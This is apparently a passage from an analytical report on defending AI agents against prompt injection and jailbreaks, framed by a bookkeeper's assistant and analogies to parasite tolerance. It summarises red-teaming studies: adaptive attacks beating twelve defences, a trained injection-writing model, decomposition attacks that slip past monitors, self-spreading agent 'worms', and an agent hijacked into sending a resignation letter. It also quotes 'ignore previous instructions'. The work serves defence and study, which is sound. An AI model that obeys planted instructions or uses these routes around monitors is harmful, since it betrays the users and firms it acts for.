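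A firm can put a dollar figure on these drawbacks. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant handles 400 tasks a month and CaMeL makes it fail at 13% of them, leaving the bookkeeper to do 52 by hand. At ten minutes each and $40 an hour, that costs about $350 a month. If the assistant obeys one planted instruction in ten, the firm's expected loss is $1,000 a month, and CaMeL covers its cost if it prevents a little over a third of that loss. If the assistant obeys only one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10, and CaMeL costs far more than it could save. A cap on payments might take the bookkeeper only a few minutes a month, so it could be worth keeping in either case.

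## Limiting the harm in what a model says

A cap on payments works because the harm comes from something the agent does. In a jailbreak, the harm often comes from the answer itself, which the provider can't take back and which mostly hurts people outside the conversation. Limiting the damage therefore means controlling what the answer says before the user receives it.

### Safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model either to help fully with a request or to decline it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, even when the user's intention is unclear. An answer breaks the limits if it would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving detailed instructions or troubleshooting. A broad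 overview of how thieves steal cars is acceptable. If the user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should decline to give even general information.

The model first learns from sample answers of three kinds: full help, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on further prompts, and graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness. The reward is

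reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness covers doing what the user asked and offering a useful alternative. In a made-up example, a full answer that seriously violates the policy scores 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe answer to part of the question scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore favors the partial answer.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety still lets a model trade some safety for helpfulness. A borderline answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.63, slightly more than the fully safe answer. The model keeps to the limits more strictly if the grader marks down small violations more sharply.

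### One question, three answers

Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks which battery, wiring and current would reliably set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The user could be preparing a fireworks display or building a bomb.

OpenAI's o3, an earlier model with refusal training, answered the original question in full, with calculations and a parts list. When the researchers then asked for the same information more bluntly, as a way to light the charge at a distance, o3 refused in one sentence. GPT-5 withheld the figures when it received the original question. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheets and a licensed technician, and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

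| Answer | What a display technician gets | What a bomb-maker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safe completion | The relevant standards, and help with getting the figures from a supplier | Pointers to public documents, without a working design |
| Full help | A design | The same design |

The technician loses some time but can still finish the job. The bomb-maker may find the data sheet too, so the safe completion protects people only to the extent that the missing details are hard to find or use.

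### Helpfulness and severity

OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, to isolate the effect of that training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those models differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on plainly harmless or malicious prompts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

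Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. Much of that gain may consist of more informative refusals, because the graders scored helpfulness only for safe answers and gave a bare refusal 1 and safety advice 2. A separate test with human reviewers, on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, is easier to interpret. The reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30%. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's.

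The severity results measure tolerance, because they show how much harm a model's unsafe answers could do. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

Such shares can fall without making the public any safer. If one model gives ten unsafe answers and another gives 20, with four serious ones each, the serious share falls from 40% to 20% but the number of serious answers is the same. The human ratings avoid this problem because they cover all answers. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training cut by a third the proportion of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, and GPT-5's proportion was half of o3's. This is good evidence that the method reduces harm in ordinary use. The evidence is weaker for determined attackers, since the prompts came from normal traffic and nobody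 adapted them to the new training.

### Outside tests of safe completion

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) found that withholding operational detail often isn't enough. It tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, on 115 sets of prompts. Within each set, the task stays the same but the user's apparent intention is harmless, ambiguous or malicious.

On ambiguous prompts, 58% of the general answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Models may give general answers to the riskier questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that vagueness makes an answer worse. But an overview can reveal a useful weakness or strategy. When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19% of the answers were unsafe. GPT-5 did this when it offered to help the fireworks user question a supplier.

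Small changes in wording also mattered. Uppaal and colleagues tried five versions of each ambiguous prompt, and on average a model answered all five safely in 53% of cases. In another 25%, some versions got safe answers and others didn't, so a user who keeps rewording a question has a good chance of getting more than the policy allows. GPT-5.4 had learned the policy but didn't reliably apply it while writing its answers. When the researchers asked it separately about prompts it had answered unsafely, it could often recognise that they called for a limited answer or a refusal.

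The exact rates are uncertain because another AI model graded the answers. On ambiguous prompts, the grader's harm scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Even so, GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 models for being helpful while staying safe.

Questions about images seem harder. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that the GPT-5 family produced safe completions more often than the other models it tested, but still only 7.9% of the time on average. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make a model's refusals more informative, while keeping them in place, by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. This doesn't require retraining.

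### Combining harmless answers

The main objection to safe completions is that a user can combine several harmless answers into something harmful. OpenAI's reward scores one answer at a time, so it can't penalise a combination. Refusal training has the same weakness, because it also allows requests that look harmless individually. Training on safe completions may make the problem somewhat worse, because the model gives partial answers where a model trained to refuse would give none.

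One reply is to monitor requests across conversations. If a monitor can connect all the requests that belong to one job, it can withhold the last piece. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the requests can't be connected. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different part of a program. The provider's records look the same whether the accounts belong to three strangers or to one person who will put the parts together, so even a better monitor couldn't use those records to tell the two cases apart.

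Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked for the whole task, but that an attacker can request in parts. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

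The limit on false positives is restrictive because a monitor that can't distinguish an attacker from other users will block only about 1% of the attacker's requests too. Each task needs about four parts, so the attacker gets all of them on the first try about 96% of the time. Blocking new accounts more often helps if most legitimate users have established accounts, but the advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn which requests pass.

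These results concern programs that a computer can assemble and test. Combining written advice into a working laboratory procedure may take skill that many users lack, so the objection is probably weaker for laboratory work, but how much weaker is unknown.

The other response is to put safeguards outside the model. A provider can verify identities, as Anthropic does for Mythos, or make new accounts expensive to create. It can also control how people use certain answers, for instance by running generated code only in an environment it supervises. Other businesses can add checks of their own. For example, a seller of pyrotechnic igniters can ask for a licence, whatever the buyer has learned from a model. Such checks burden legitimate customers, but they still work when the monitor fails to detect that requests are connected.

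### Anthropic's release pause

A developer can also keep a model from the public until its filters improve. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable ones (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

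The pause shows how heavily Anthropic relies on resistance against jailbreaks. If it could easily undo the harm from a dangerous answer, it could release a model with imperfect filters and repair the damage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The pause is a form of avoidance, because it keeps the public's manipulative inputs from reaching the model. It is also the worst kind of false positive, because it blocks every legitimate user along with the attackers.

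### Training models to resist persuasion

There is usually more time to correct a false claim than a dangerous answer, but defences that look for planted instructions miss false claims. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap for models that help investigators examine seized devices, where the suspect may have written much of what the model reads.

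A developer could train the model to hold firm when someone disputes its answer, but Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) found in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* that this can also make it reject true corrections. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, with one trying to persuade the other through logic, emotion or claims of expertise. At each turn the researchers generated several possible replies and continued the conversation from each. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

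The researchers trained one group of models only on examples of resisting a false claim, another only on examples of accepting a true one, and a third on an equal mix. They tested the models on conversations in which half the arguments were right and half were wrong, and measured in a separate test how often the models adopted misinformation. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model.

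| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a true correction | Adopted misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

The model trained to resist rejects or ignores most true corrections, but someone who looked only at the misinformation test would choose it. It also kept no more of its correct answers than the untrained model, perhaps because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all. The trade-off was clearer in the smaller Mistral-7B, where resistance training raised the share of correct answers the model kept from 25.3% to 64.7% but reduced the share of true corrections it accepted from 65.6% to 22.4%.

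Balanced training worked because the model learned to compare the two answers. For a smaller Llama model, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one were enough to predict about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. Comparing answers this way is sensible for trivia, where the model has relevant knowledge. It gives the bookkeeper little protection against a fraudster, because a model has no reason to find a supplier's real account number more plausible than a false one.

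### Later results on pressure and evidence

More recent research separates giving in to pressure from responding to evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, asked four small open models a question, then either insisted on a wrong answer or supplied a reference note supporting the right one. Before any extra training, the models abandoned 17% to 74% of their correct answers under pressure. They corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after reading the note, but fewer when the user presented the same text as a personal opinion.

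Training models to resist pressure often made them worse at responding to evidence. In one fact-checking test, it reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave in by 33 percentage points, but also cut its rate of justified corrections by about 50 points. Training on both goals together failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why balanced training helped less here than in the trivia experiment.

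The experiment's notes always supported the correct answer, so a model that believed every note would score perfectly. The experiment can show that a model has become too stubborn, but it doesn't test whether the model would recognise a forged note.

The trade-off may be smaller when a model has space to think. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), giving in and correcting genuine mistakes look like one tendency when a short reply limit cuts off the model's reasoning. With full replies, the two can be told apart, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A firm should therefore test its assistant at the reply length it will use.

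Current models still give in fairly often. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student insists that correct engineering homework is wrong. On problems the models could solve themselves, proprietary models agreed with the student 12.4% of the time and open-weight models 34.6%. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, agreed 1.6% of the time. But the benchmark rewards firmness, so a buyer would also need to know how often the model accepts a correction when the student is right.

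### Keeping unverified claims open to correction

A tolerant assistant can wait to decide whether a claim is true. In the meantime, it can record where the claim came from, limit what depends on it and keep it easy to revise. When someone emails that Harlow Paper has changed banks, the assistant would save the new account number as unconfirmed, with the sender and date, next to the old number. If the bookkeeper asks where to send a payment, the assistant would explain that the new number came in an email from an unfamiliar address, and that the firm has always paid a different one.

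The warning has to be that specific. Breitinger and colleagues count a manipulation as successful unless the model's warning points the investigator to the error, because people tend to check automated results less carefully than their own work. A general reminder that emails can be wrong would not protect the bookkeeper.

The firm would also block payments to the new account number until someone had phoned the supplier on a number from the firm's older records. The call matters even if the assistant has no access to the bank, because the bookkeeper may act on what the assistant reports.

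Suppose the firm receives 30 notices of changed bank details a year, and one is fraudulent. At ten minutes a call and $40 an hour, calling to check all 30 costs $200. If the fraudulent notice would have diverted an $8,000 payment, the calls are well worth making. An assistant that rejected all such notices would also stop the fraud, but it would send payments to old accounts in the other 29 cases.

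Revising a claim also requires the record, mentioned earlier, of which other notes depend on it. Investigators already take a similar precaution by preserving the original evidence and letting the model work on a copy, so they can repeat the analysis if they discover a manipulation.

Researchers have tested several parts of this approach. The CaMeL experiments tested a way to track where values came from, but against planted instructions rather than false claims. Chen and colleagues tested restoring an agent's memory from backups, which also removes legitimate changes. The persuasion experiments measured whether models accept corrections in conversation, but not whether they would also repair their notes.

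False claims don't always work even without such precautions. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which planting comments that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. A firm can test its own assistant by planting false and genuine changes of bank details in a copy of its mailbox. It should record whether the assistant names the source, whether the payment waits for confirmation and, once someone corrects the number, whether the wrong one remains anywhere in the assistant's notes. The genuine changes will show how long honest suppliers wait to be paid.

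## Predicting how attackers will adapt

A fraudster who learns that a firm phones its suppliers before paying into a new account can look for a firm that doesn't, or for a trick that works despite the call. A defence that works today may therefore work less well in a year. A theory from biology predicts that tolerance will last longer than resistance. It applies to some people who manipulate AI models, but not to thieves, because a damage limit reduces what they can steal.

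### Why parasites adapt to resistance

Resistance harms parasites, so a parasite that can get round it leaves more offspring than its rivals. Read and colleagues explain that parasites tend to stay ahead of their hosts because they have shorter generations and because resistance usually reduces a parasite's fitness more than infection reduces a host's. Even a successful resistance gene stops being useful as it spreads, because parasites either evolve to get round it or die out.

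Tolerance doesn't harm parasites, so it doesn't select for parasites that can overcome it. Roy and Kirchner predicted in 2000 that tolerance genes would tend to spread through the whole host population. Tolerant hosts survive infection and keep the parasite common, and may make it more common, so the gene remains useful even when nearly every host has it. If so, breeding for tolerance should keep working for longer than breeding for resistance.

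How much a parasite benefits from its host's tolerance depends on which kind of harm the host tolerates. *Maintenance of host variation in tolerance to pathogens and parasites* (2008) distinguishes tolerance that keeps hosts alive from tolerance that keeps them fertile. Longer survival gives the parasite more time to spread, while the host's fertility doesn't affect it.

More parasites can cause more deaths among hosts without protection. In *Assessing the public health impact of tolerance-based therapies with mathematical models* (2018), Hozé, Bonhoeffer and Regoes compared a treatment that speeds recovery with one that only prevents death. In their model of a lifelong infection, the infected share of the population rose from 11% to 93% as more patients received the treatment that only prevents death, because those patients lived longer and infected more people. This treatment led to more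 deaths than no treatment unless more than about half of patients received it. For a two-week illness like flu, it raised infections by only 2% and reduced deaths.

Tolerance can also make the parasite more dangerous. A strain that kills quickly normally has little time to spread, but tolerant hosts remove that disadvantage by surviving longer. In models by Miller, White and Boots (2006), parasites could become more harmful when hosts were tolerant. Because every host in those models was tolerant, the death rate did not rise, but the total number of deaths could. *Tolerance-conferring defensive symbionts and the evolution of parasite virulence* modelled hosts that get their tolerance from a helpful microbe. The parasite always became more harmful, and the host population shrank in every case tested.

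### Marek's disease

The best-known example is Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens. Until the 1950s, it mostly caused mild paralysis, but some of today's strains kill every unvaccinated bird they infect. Since 1970, farmers have used vaccines that keep birds alive but don't stop them from catching or spreading the virus.

In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) infected groups of ten vaccinated or ten unvaccinated chickens with strains of a virus, and housed each group with ten healthy, unvaccinated birds. The two deadliest strains killed all the unvaccinated carriers within ten days, before they had shed much virus, and none of their companions caught it. Vaccinated carriers lived for 30 days or more, and all their companions caught the virus and died.

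The vaccine provided some resistance as well as tolerance. At any given time, vaccinated birds shed less virus than unvaccinated birds infected with the same strain. But they lived so much longer that they shed far more of the deadliest strains in total. In another experiment, which imitated a commercial flock, the deadliest strain also spread from vaccinated birds to other vaccinated birds, so it could persist on farms that vaccinate every chick.

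These experiments show that vaccination can keep very deadly strains in circulation, but not that it created them. Read and colleagues point out that poultry farming changed in other ways over the same period. For example, farmers began slaughtering meat chickens at about half the previous age, which would also favour strains that kill quickly. Bull and Antia (2022) caution in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* that the theory relies heavily on one trade-off among a strain's ability to spread, how often it kills and how fast hosts recover.

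Leaky vaccines can also protect a carrier's neighbours. *Livestock disease resilience* describes a later experiment in which unvaccinated birds fell ill less often when they lived with vaccinated carriers than with unvaccinated ones. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* attributes such effects to dose, since vaccinated animals often carry less of the pathogen and so pass on less. Vaccinating carriers may endanger their neighbours if the carriers would otherwise die before spreading the virus, but protect them if the carriers would have spread it anyway, because the neighbours receive a smaller dose.

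### Thieves and parasites

A parasite succeeds by reproducing, and the harm to its host is a side effect. A thief profits from the harm itself, because the victim's lost money is the thief's gain. An attacker's average profit is

profit per attempt = chance of success × gain per success − cost per attempt

Suppose each fraudulent email costs $1 to write and send, one in 100 works, and a success brings in $500. The thief makes an average of $4 per email. Training that halves the model's chance of being fooled cuts that profit to $1.50, and so does a cap on payments that halves the gain. The thief therefore has as much reason to get round the cap as the training. They might ask for several small payments, or for something the cap doesn't cover, such as client records.

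A low enough cap may drive the thief away. If it limits the gain to $50, the thief loses 50 cents on every email. So a damage limit can reduce the harm from each attempt and, unlike tolerance in animals, the number of attempts. But the thief may move to a firm without a cap.

Other measures help the victim without affecting the attacker. If an insurer repays the firm, the thief keeps the $500 and has nothing to adapt to. Insurance is closer to what biologists mean by tolerance, and it has the same drawback of leaving attacks common, because fraud stays profitable.

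| Attacker | What the attacker gains | A measure that leaves the gain alone | A measure that reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | The diverted payment | Insurance | A cap on payments |
| Data thief | A copy of client records | Help for the affected clients | Keeping the records out of the assistant's reach |
| Vandal | The loss of the files | Insurance | A protected backup |
| Author of text that copies itself | More copies | A cap on payments | A limit on messages to other agents |
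| Prankster | A silly answer | Almost any limit on actions | A check on the answer before anyone sees it |

The biological prediction holds for pranksters. When Google searched the public web for prompt injections, it found a site with invisible instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. Payment caps, sandboxes and backups don't stop this prank, so they give its author no reason to improve it.

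The prediction fails for attackers who simply want to cause damage. Google also found pages with commands that would delete all the files on a user's computer. If the user can restore those files from a backup, the attacker's obvious next step is to destroy the backup too. Chen and colleagues simulated that step in the recovery tests described earlier, and only the backups the agent couldn't reach survived.

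The most common kind of attacker varies by setting. Most of the injections Google found on web pages were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to guide AI systems or keep them away, and only a few aimed to steal data. OpenAI reports that attacks on ChatGPT most often try to make it send private information from a conversation to someone else. A firm whose assistant handles money or private data should therefore expect attackers to adapt to its damage limits.

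### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

There is strong laboratory evidence that attackers can get round resistance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

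One of the defences marks text by its source, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Prepared attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore injections, the success rate rose from 2% with prepared attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Three of the four detectors missed more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth missed 71%.

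The attackers often didn't need new types of attack. For defences that add instructions or markings to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it. The original tests had used attacks that were too weak, so the drop in performance in those cases doesn't show adaptation in the biological sense, in which a parasite evolves a new trait.

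People also found attacks that automated search missed. In an online contest with more than 500 participants, people as a group succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while automated search succeeded on 69%. A buyer who relies on an automated test may therefore overestimate a defence, even if the test adapts to it.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the work by training a small language model to write injections, rewarding it whenever the target model followed one. The attacker had access only to the target's answers and was trained on 100 examples of one question-answering task. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, attacks written in advance succeeded 4% to 7% of the time on average across 13 sets of tasks. The trained attacker succeeded 87% of the time on one attempt and almost always within ten.

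In AgentDojo's office, travel and banking tasks, no prepared attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model. The trained attacker succeeded on 24% of single attempts and in 38% of cases within ten attempts. Training on more varied tasks raised those rates to 52% and 75%.

Yin and colleagues also tested seven defences on a small open model. None resisted the attacker while keeping the model useful. The more aggressive defences stopped more attacks but also blocked harmless text.

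A firm can't learn from either study how often attacks will succeed in practice. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not what resources that would take. Many of the models were also small or are now old. Opus 5, with its added safeguards, did far better in Anthropic's browser test, but apparently nobody had adapted the attacks to it. The missing evidence is a test of the best current systems by people who know how those systems work and have months to attack them.

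### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have also changed their methods in practice. According to OpenAI, an early injection could be as simple as an instruction added to a Wikipedia article, and models without relevant training often obeyed it. As models became harder to fool this way, attackers turned to the tricks that people use on each other, such as the "compliance" email described earlier. The biological theory predicts this response to resistance. However, OpenAI gives no counts, and attackers also have more believable stories to tell now that agents do more kinds of work.

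Most attempts at prompt injection on the public web are still crude. Google searched for familiar injection phrases in a web archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google found few advanced ones.

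The search method may partly explain this, because an attacker who writes like a colleague doesn't need a phrase like "ignore previous instructions". The archive also leaves out most social media, and nobody can search private email this way. Google's figures are better evidence of growing interest than of attackers' lack of skill.

Crude injections can still work on weak models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) found that smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received web pages as plain text, and less often when the input preserved the page's structure.

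Some prompt injection attacks already aim to make money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler discovered. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that criminals are developing, refining and advertising injection tools on closed forums. Cybersecurity Dive gives the price as $150 a month.

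A market of this kind speeds up adaptation, since one skilled person can find a way round a defence and sell it to many customers. A damage limit can deter those customers. A buyer who gains $500 per success needs about one success every three months to cover the $150 monthly subscription. If victims cap the gain at $50, the buyer needs three successes a month.

### What a refusal teaches an attacker

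Attackers adapt faster when they can see how close each attempt came to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search each detector's verdict and confidence score, so it could keep the changes that lowered the score. Access to scores also let an attack get past BASIS, the detector that predicts whether a model will obey. Developers should therefore avoid showing scores to users.

An attacker learns much less from a plain refusal than from a success. Yin and colleagues explain that a failed attempt only rules out one wording or strategy, whereas a success reveals a weakness to build on. When they gave rare successes more weight in training, their attacker's average single-attempt success rate rose from 57% to 87%. An attacker who has never succeeded learns slowly, even from hundreds of refusals.

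Tolerating manipulation may give attackers the examples they need to adapt, if they can see which attempts succeed. If the assistant obeys a planted instruction but a rule silently stops the outgoing message, the attacker receives nothing and can't easily tell whether the model obeyed or ignored the instruction. But if a capped payment of $50 arrives, the attacker knows that the wording works.

An attacker who emails the bookkeeper's assistant usually receives no refusal message. But the attacker can subscribe to the same product, set up a similar mailbox and practise there, where every refusal and warning is visible. Vague refusals would slow this down a little, but honest users need to know why their work stopped.

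Keeping a defence's design secret may also help less than developers hope. MELON, one of the twelve defences, relies on a hidden test that attackers supposedly can't anticipate. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

### OpenAI's retraining loop for Atlas

If attackers keep adapting, a developer can try to adapt faster. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to do this for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent.

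OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection and try again several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI then uses the attacker's successes and failures to train it further.

In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. The attacker could also lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, using some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

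OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that still work and releases the improved version to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. When OpenAI detects a new technique in real use, it can add that technique to this process.

Parasites stay ahead of their hosts partly because they have shorter generations, and the loop addresses this problem. A host population needs many generations to spread a new defence, but OpenAI can update every copy of its agent at once. OpenAI's attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which the company doesn't show to users. A developer who releases a model's weights can't keep that advantage, because anyone can run the model and read its reasoning.

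Training against a live attacker is better than training on a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that, in earlier work on image-recognition models, training produced meaningful robustness only when researchers searched for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. The loop therefore protects best against attacks that OpenAI's attacker can find, and the contest results suggest that people will find others.

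OpenAI gives no figures for how much each round reduces successful attacks, or how long the improvement lasts. It expects to keep working on prompt injection for years. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise describes it as a problem Google can't solve once and move on from. For a buyer, a product's resistance therefore depends partly on how quickly its developer updates it. An assistant that scored well in March and hasn't changed since may be easier to manipulate by December.

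### Fixed rules and learned filters

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, but none was a fixed rule on actions, such as a payment cap or CaMeL's checks on where a value came from, so their results can't show that rules hold up better than filters. There is still good reason to expect that they do, because searching for better wording doesn't help an attacker get past a payment cap.

Rules fail when they permit something harmful. Two of the attacks described earlier stayed within the rules. The attack on Claude Cowork used a permitted website, and the attack on CaMeL's computer-use agent steered the agent between permitted steps.

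Such gaps are often easier to close than gaps in a filter. Anthropic's fix for Cowork blocks that route however the planted text is worded, whereas retraining a filter on one successful attack doesn't ensure that it will catch the next one if the wording changes. But someone still has to find each gap, and every new tool the agent receives may open another.

The low attack success rates for rule-based systems also need careful interpretation. Several of CaMeL's come from AgentDojo, where MetaSecAlign's rates were almost as low until attackers adapted. CaMeL's score is more reliable because its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried, but the score gives little information about harm that the guarantee doesn't cover.

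In a harder test, hundreds of skilled people would know exactly which rules apply and earn money for any loss they cause. A theft made up of many small payments should count as a successful attack, even if every payment followed the rules. This would measure whether attackers can adapt to the damage limits, which a test that counts only broken rules would miss.

### Harm to less protected systems

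In the chicken experiments, the vaccinated birds did well and their unvaccinated neighbours died. Similarly, *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* found that when bacteria evolve to tolerate a virus, the virus may evolve traits that harm bacteria without that tolerance. *Avoiding the tragedies of parasite tolerance in Darwinian beekeeping* reports that tolerance in honeybees can leave more infected bees in the environment, which then infect other species.

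A well-protected AI agent could endanger others in a similar way. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm caps payments and makes nightly backups, so an instruction planted in an email does it little harm. The email may go unnoticed in the mailbox for weeks, and the firm's assistant may quote it in messages to suppliers, whose assistants have no payment cap. Without the damage limits, a large loss would probably have led someone to find the email on the first day.

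*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) showed in a controlled setting that such text can spread by itself. Zha and Wang tested three open-source systems for running agents that keep notes between sessions and share messaging channels. Once an agent had saved the planted text in its own files, it could later reread it and pass it on to others. The text travelled through three successive agents on different systems without human action after the start, and it still worked after agents had summarised or reworded it.

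Ordinary permission limits didn't stop the spread, because every agent acted within its permissions. Agents with few permissions could also pass instructions to agents with more, which trusted them as fellow agents. Zha and Wang withheld the names of the systems while the developers worked on fixes, and they describe compliance rates only as "high" or "lower". Their experiments show that this kind of spread is possible, but not how fast it would happen among agents in ordinary use.

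Epidemiologists estimate spread by counting how many new infections each case causes. For agents, a rough version is

new cases per case = agents contacted per day × days before cleaning × chance that each obeys

If a manipulated assistant keeps the manipulative text in its notes for three days, sends it to ten other assistants a day, and one in 20 recipients obeys it, each case leads to 1.5 more. A hundred cases lead to 150 new ones, which lead to another 225. If the firm removes the text from the assistant's notes within a day, each case leads to at most 0.5 more and the spread dies out. If limiting the damage hides the problem for 30 days, each case leads to 15 more.

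A firm's choice of damage limit therefore matters to other firms. A limit on messages to other agents directly slows the spread. A payment cap does not, and it can delay investigation. Sending an alert whenever a limit blocks something can speed up cleanup, provided that someone responds.

Zha and Wang propose rules that interrupt the cycle at several points. Outside text that an agent has saved can't return to the model as trusted notes, free-form summaries can't enter trusted memory, and the agent loses its riskier powers after it reads something from outside. The rules blocked all the attacks the researchers had demonstrated and let ordinary work continue. The researchers also proved that, under the assumptions of their mathematical model, the rules prevent text from spreading this way through saved files. The proof doesn't cover a manipulated agent that forwards the text without saving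 it, so a firm would still need to limit what its assistant sends to others.

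## Choosing a mix of resistance and tolerance

Every defence costs something, even when no one attacks. A firm can compare defences by adding the losses from successful attacks to the cost of interrupted work for each one and looking for the lowest total. The result depends on a few uncertain figures, some of which attackers can change.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A company runs an email agent for many small firms. Each month the agent handles 1,000,000 legitimate tasks and faces 1,000 attacks. With no added defences, 2% of the attacks succeed and each success costs $5,000, so the monthly loss is $100,000.

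The company could add a filter, which cuts the attack success rate to 0.4% but blocks 0.2% of legitimate tasks, and each blocked task costs $2 in lost time. It could also add a damage limit, which caps each loss at $250 but requires approval for 3% of legitimate tasks, and each approval costs 50 cents.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Loss from attacks | Cost of interruptions | Total | Total if the filter stops nothing |
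|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Filter | 4 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 | $104,000 |
| Damage limit | 20 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Both | 4 | $1,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |

Before attackers adapt, the three defended options differ by only $4,000. The last column shows the costs if attackers adapt until the filter is useless, as nearly happened to most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. The filter alone then costs more than no defence, because it still blocks 2,000 legitimate tasks a month. With the damage limit, a useless filter adds only $4,000 to the total cost.

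### Where the ranking changes

The cost of interruptions stays the same however many attacks arrive, while the losses grow with each one. If A is the number of attacks a month, the totals are:

| Defence | Monthly cost | Cheapest option when A is |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 × A | Below 50 |
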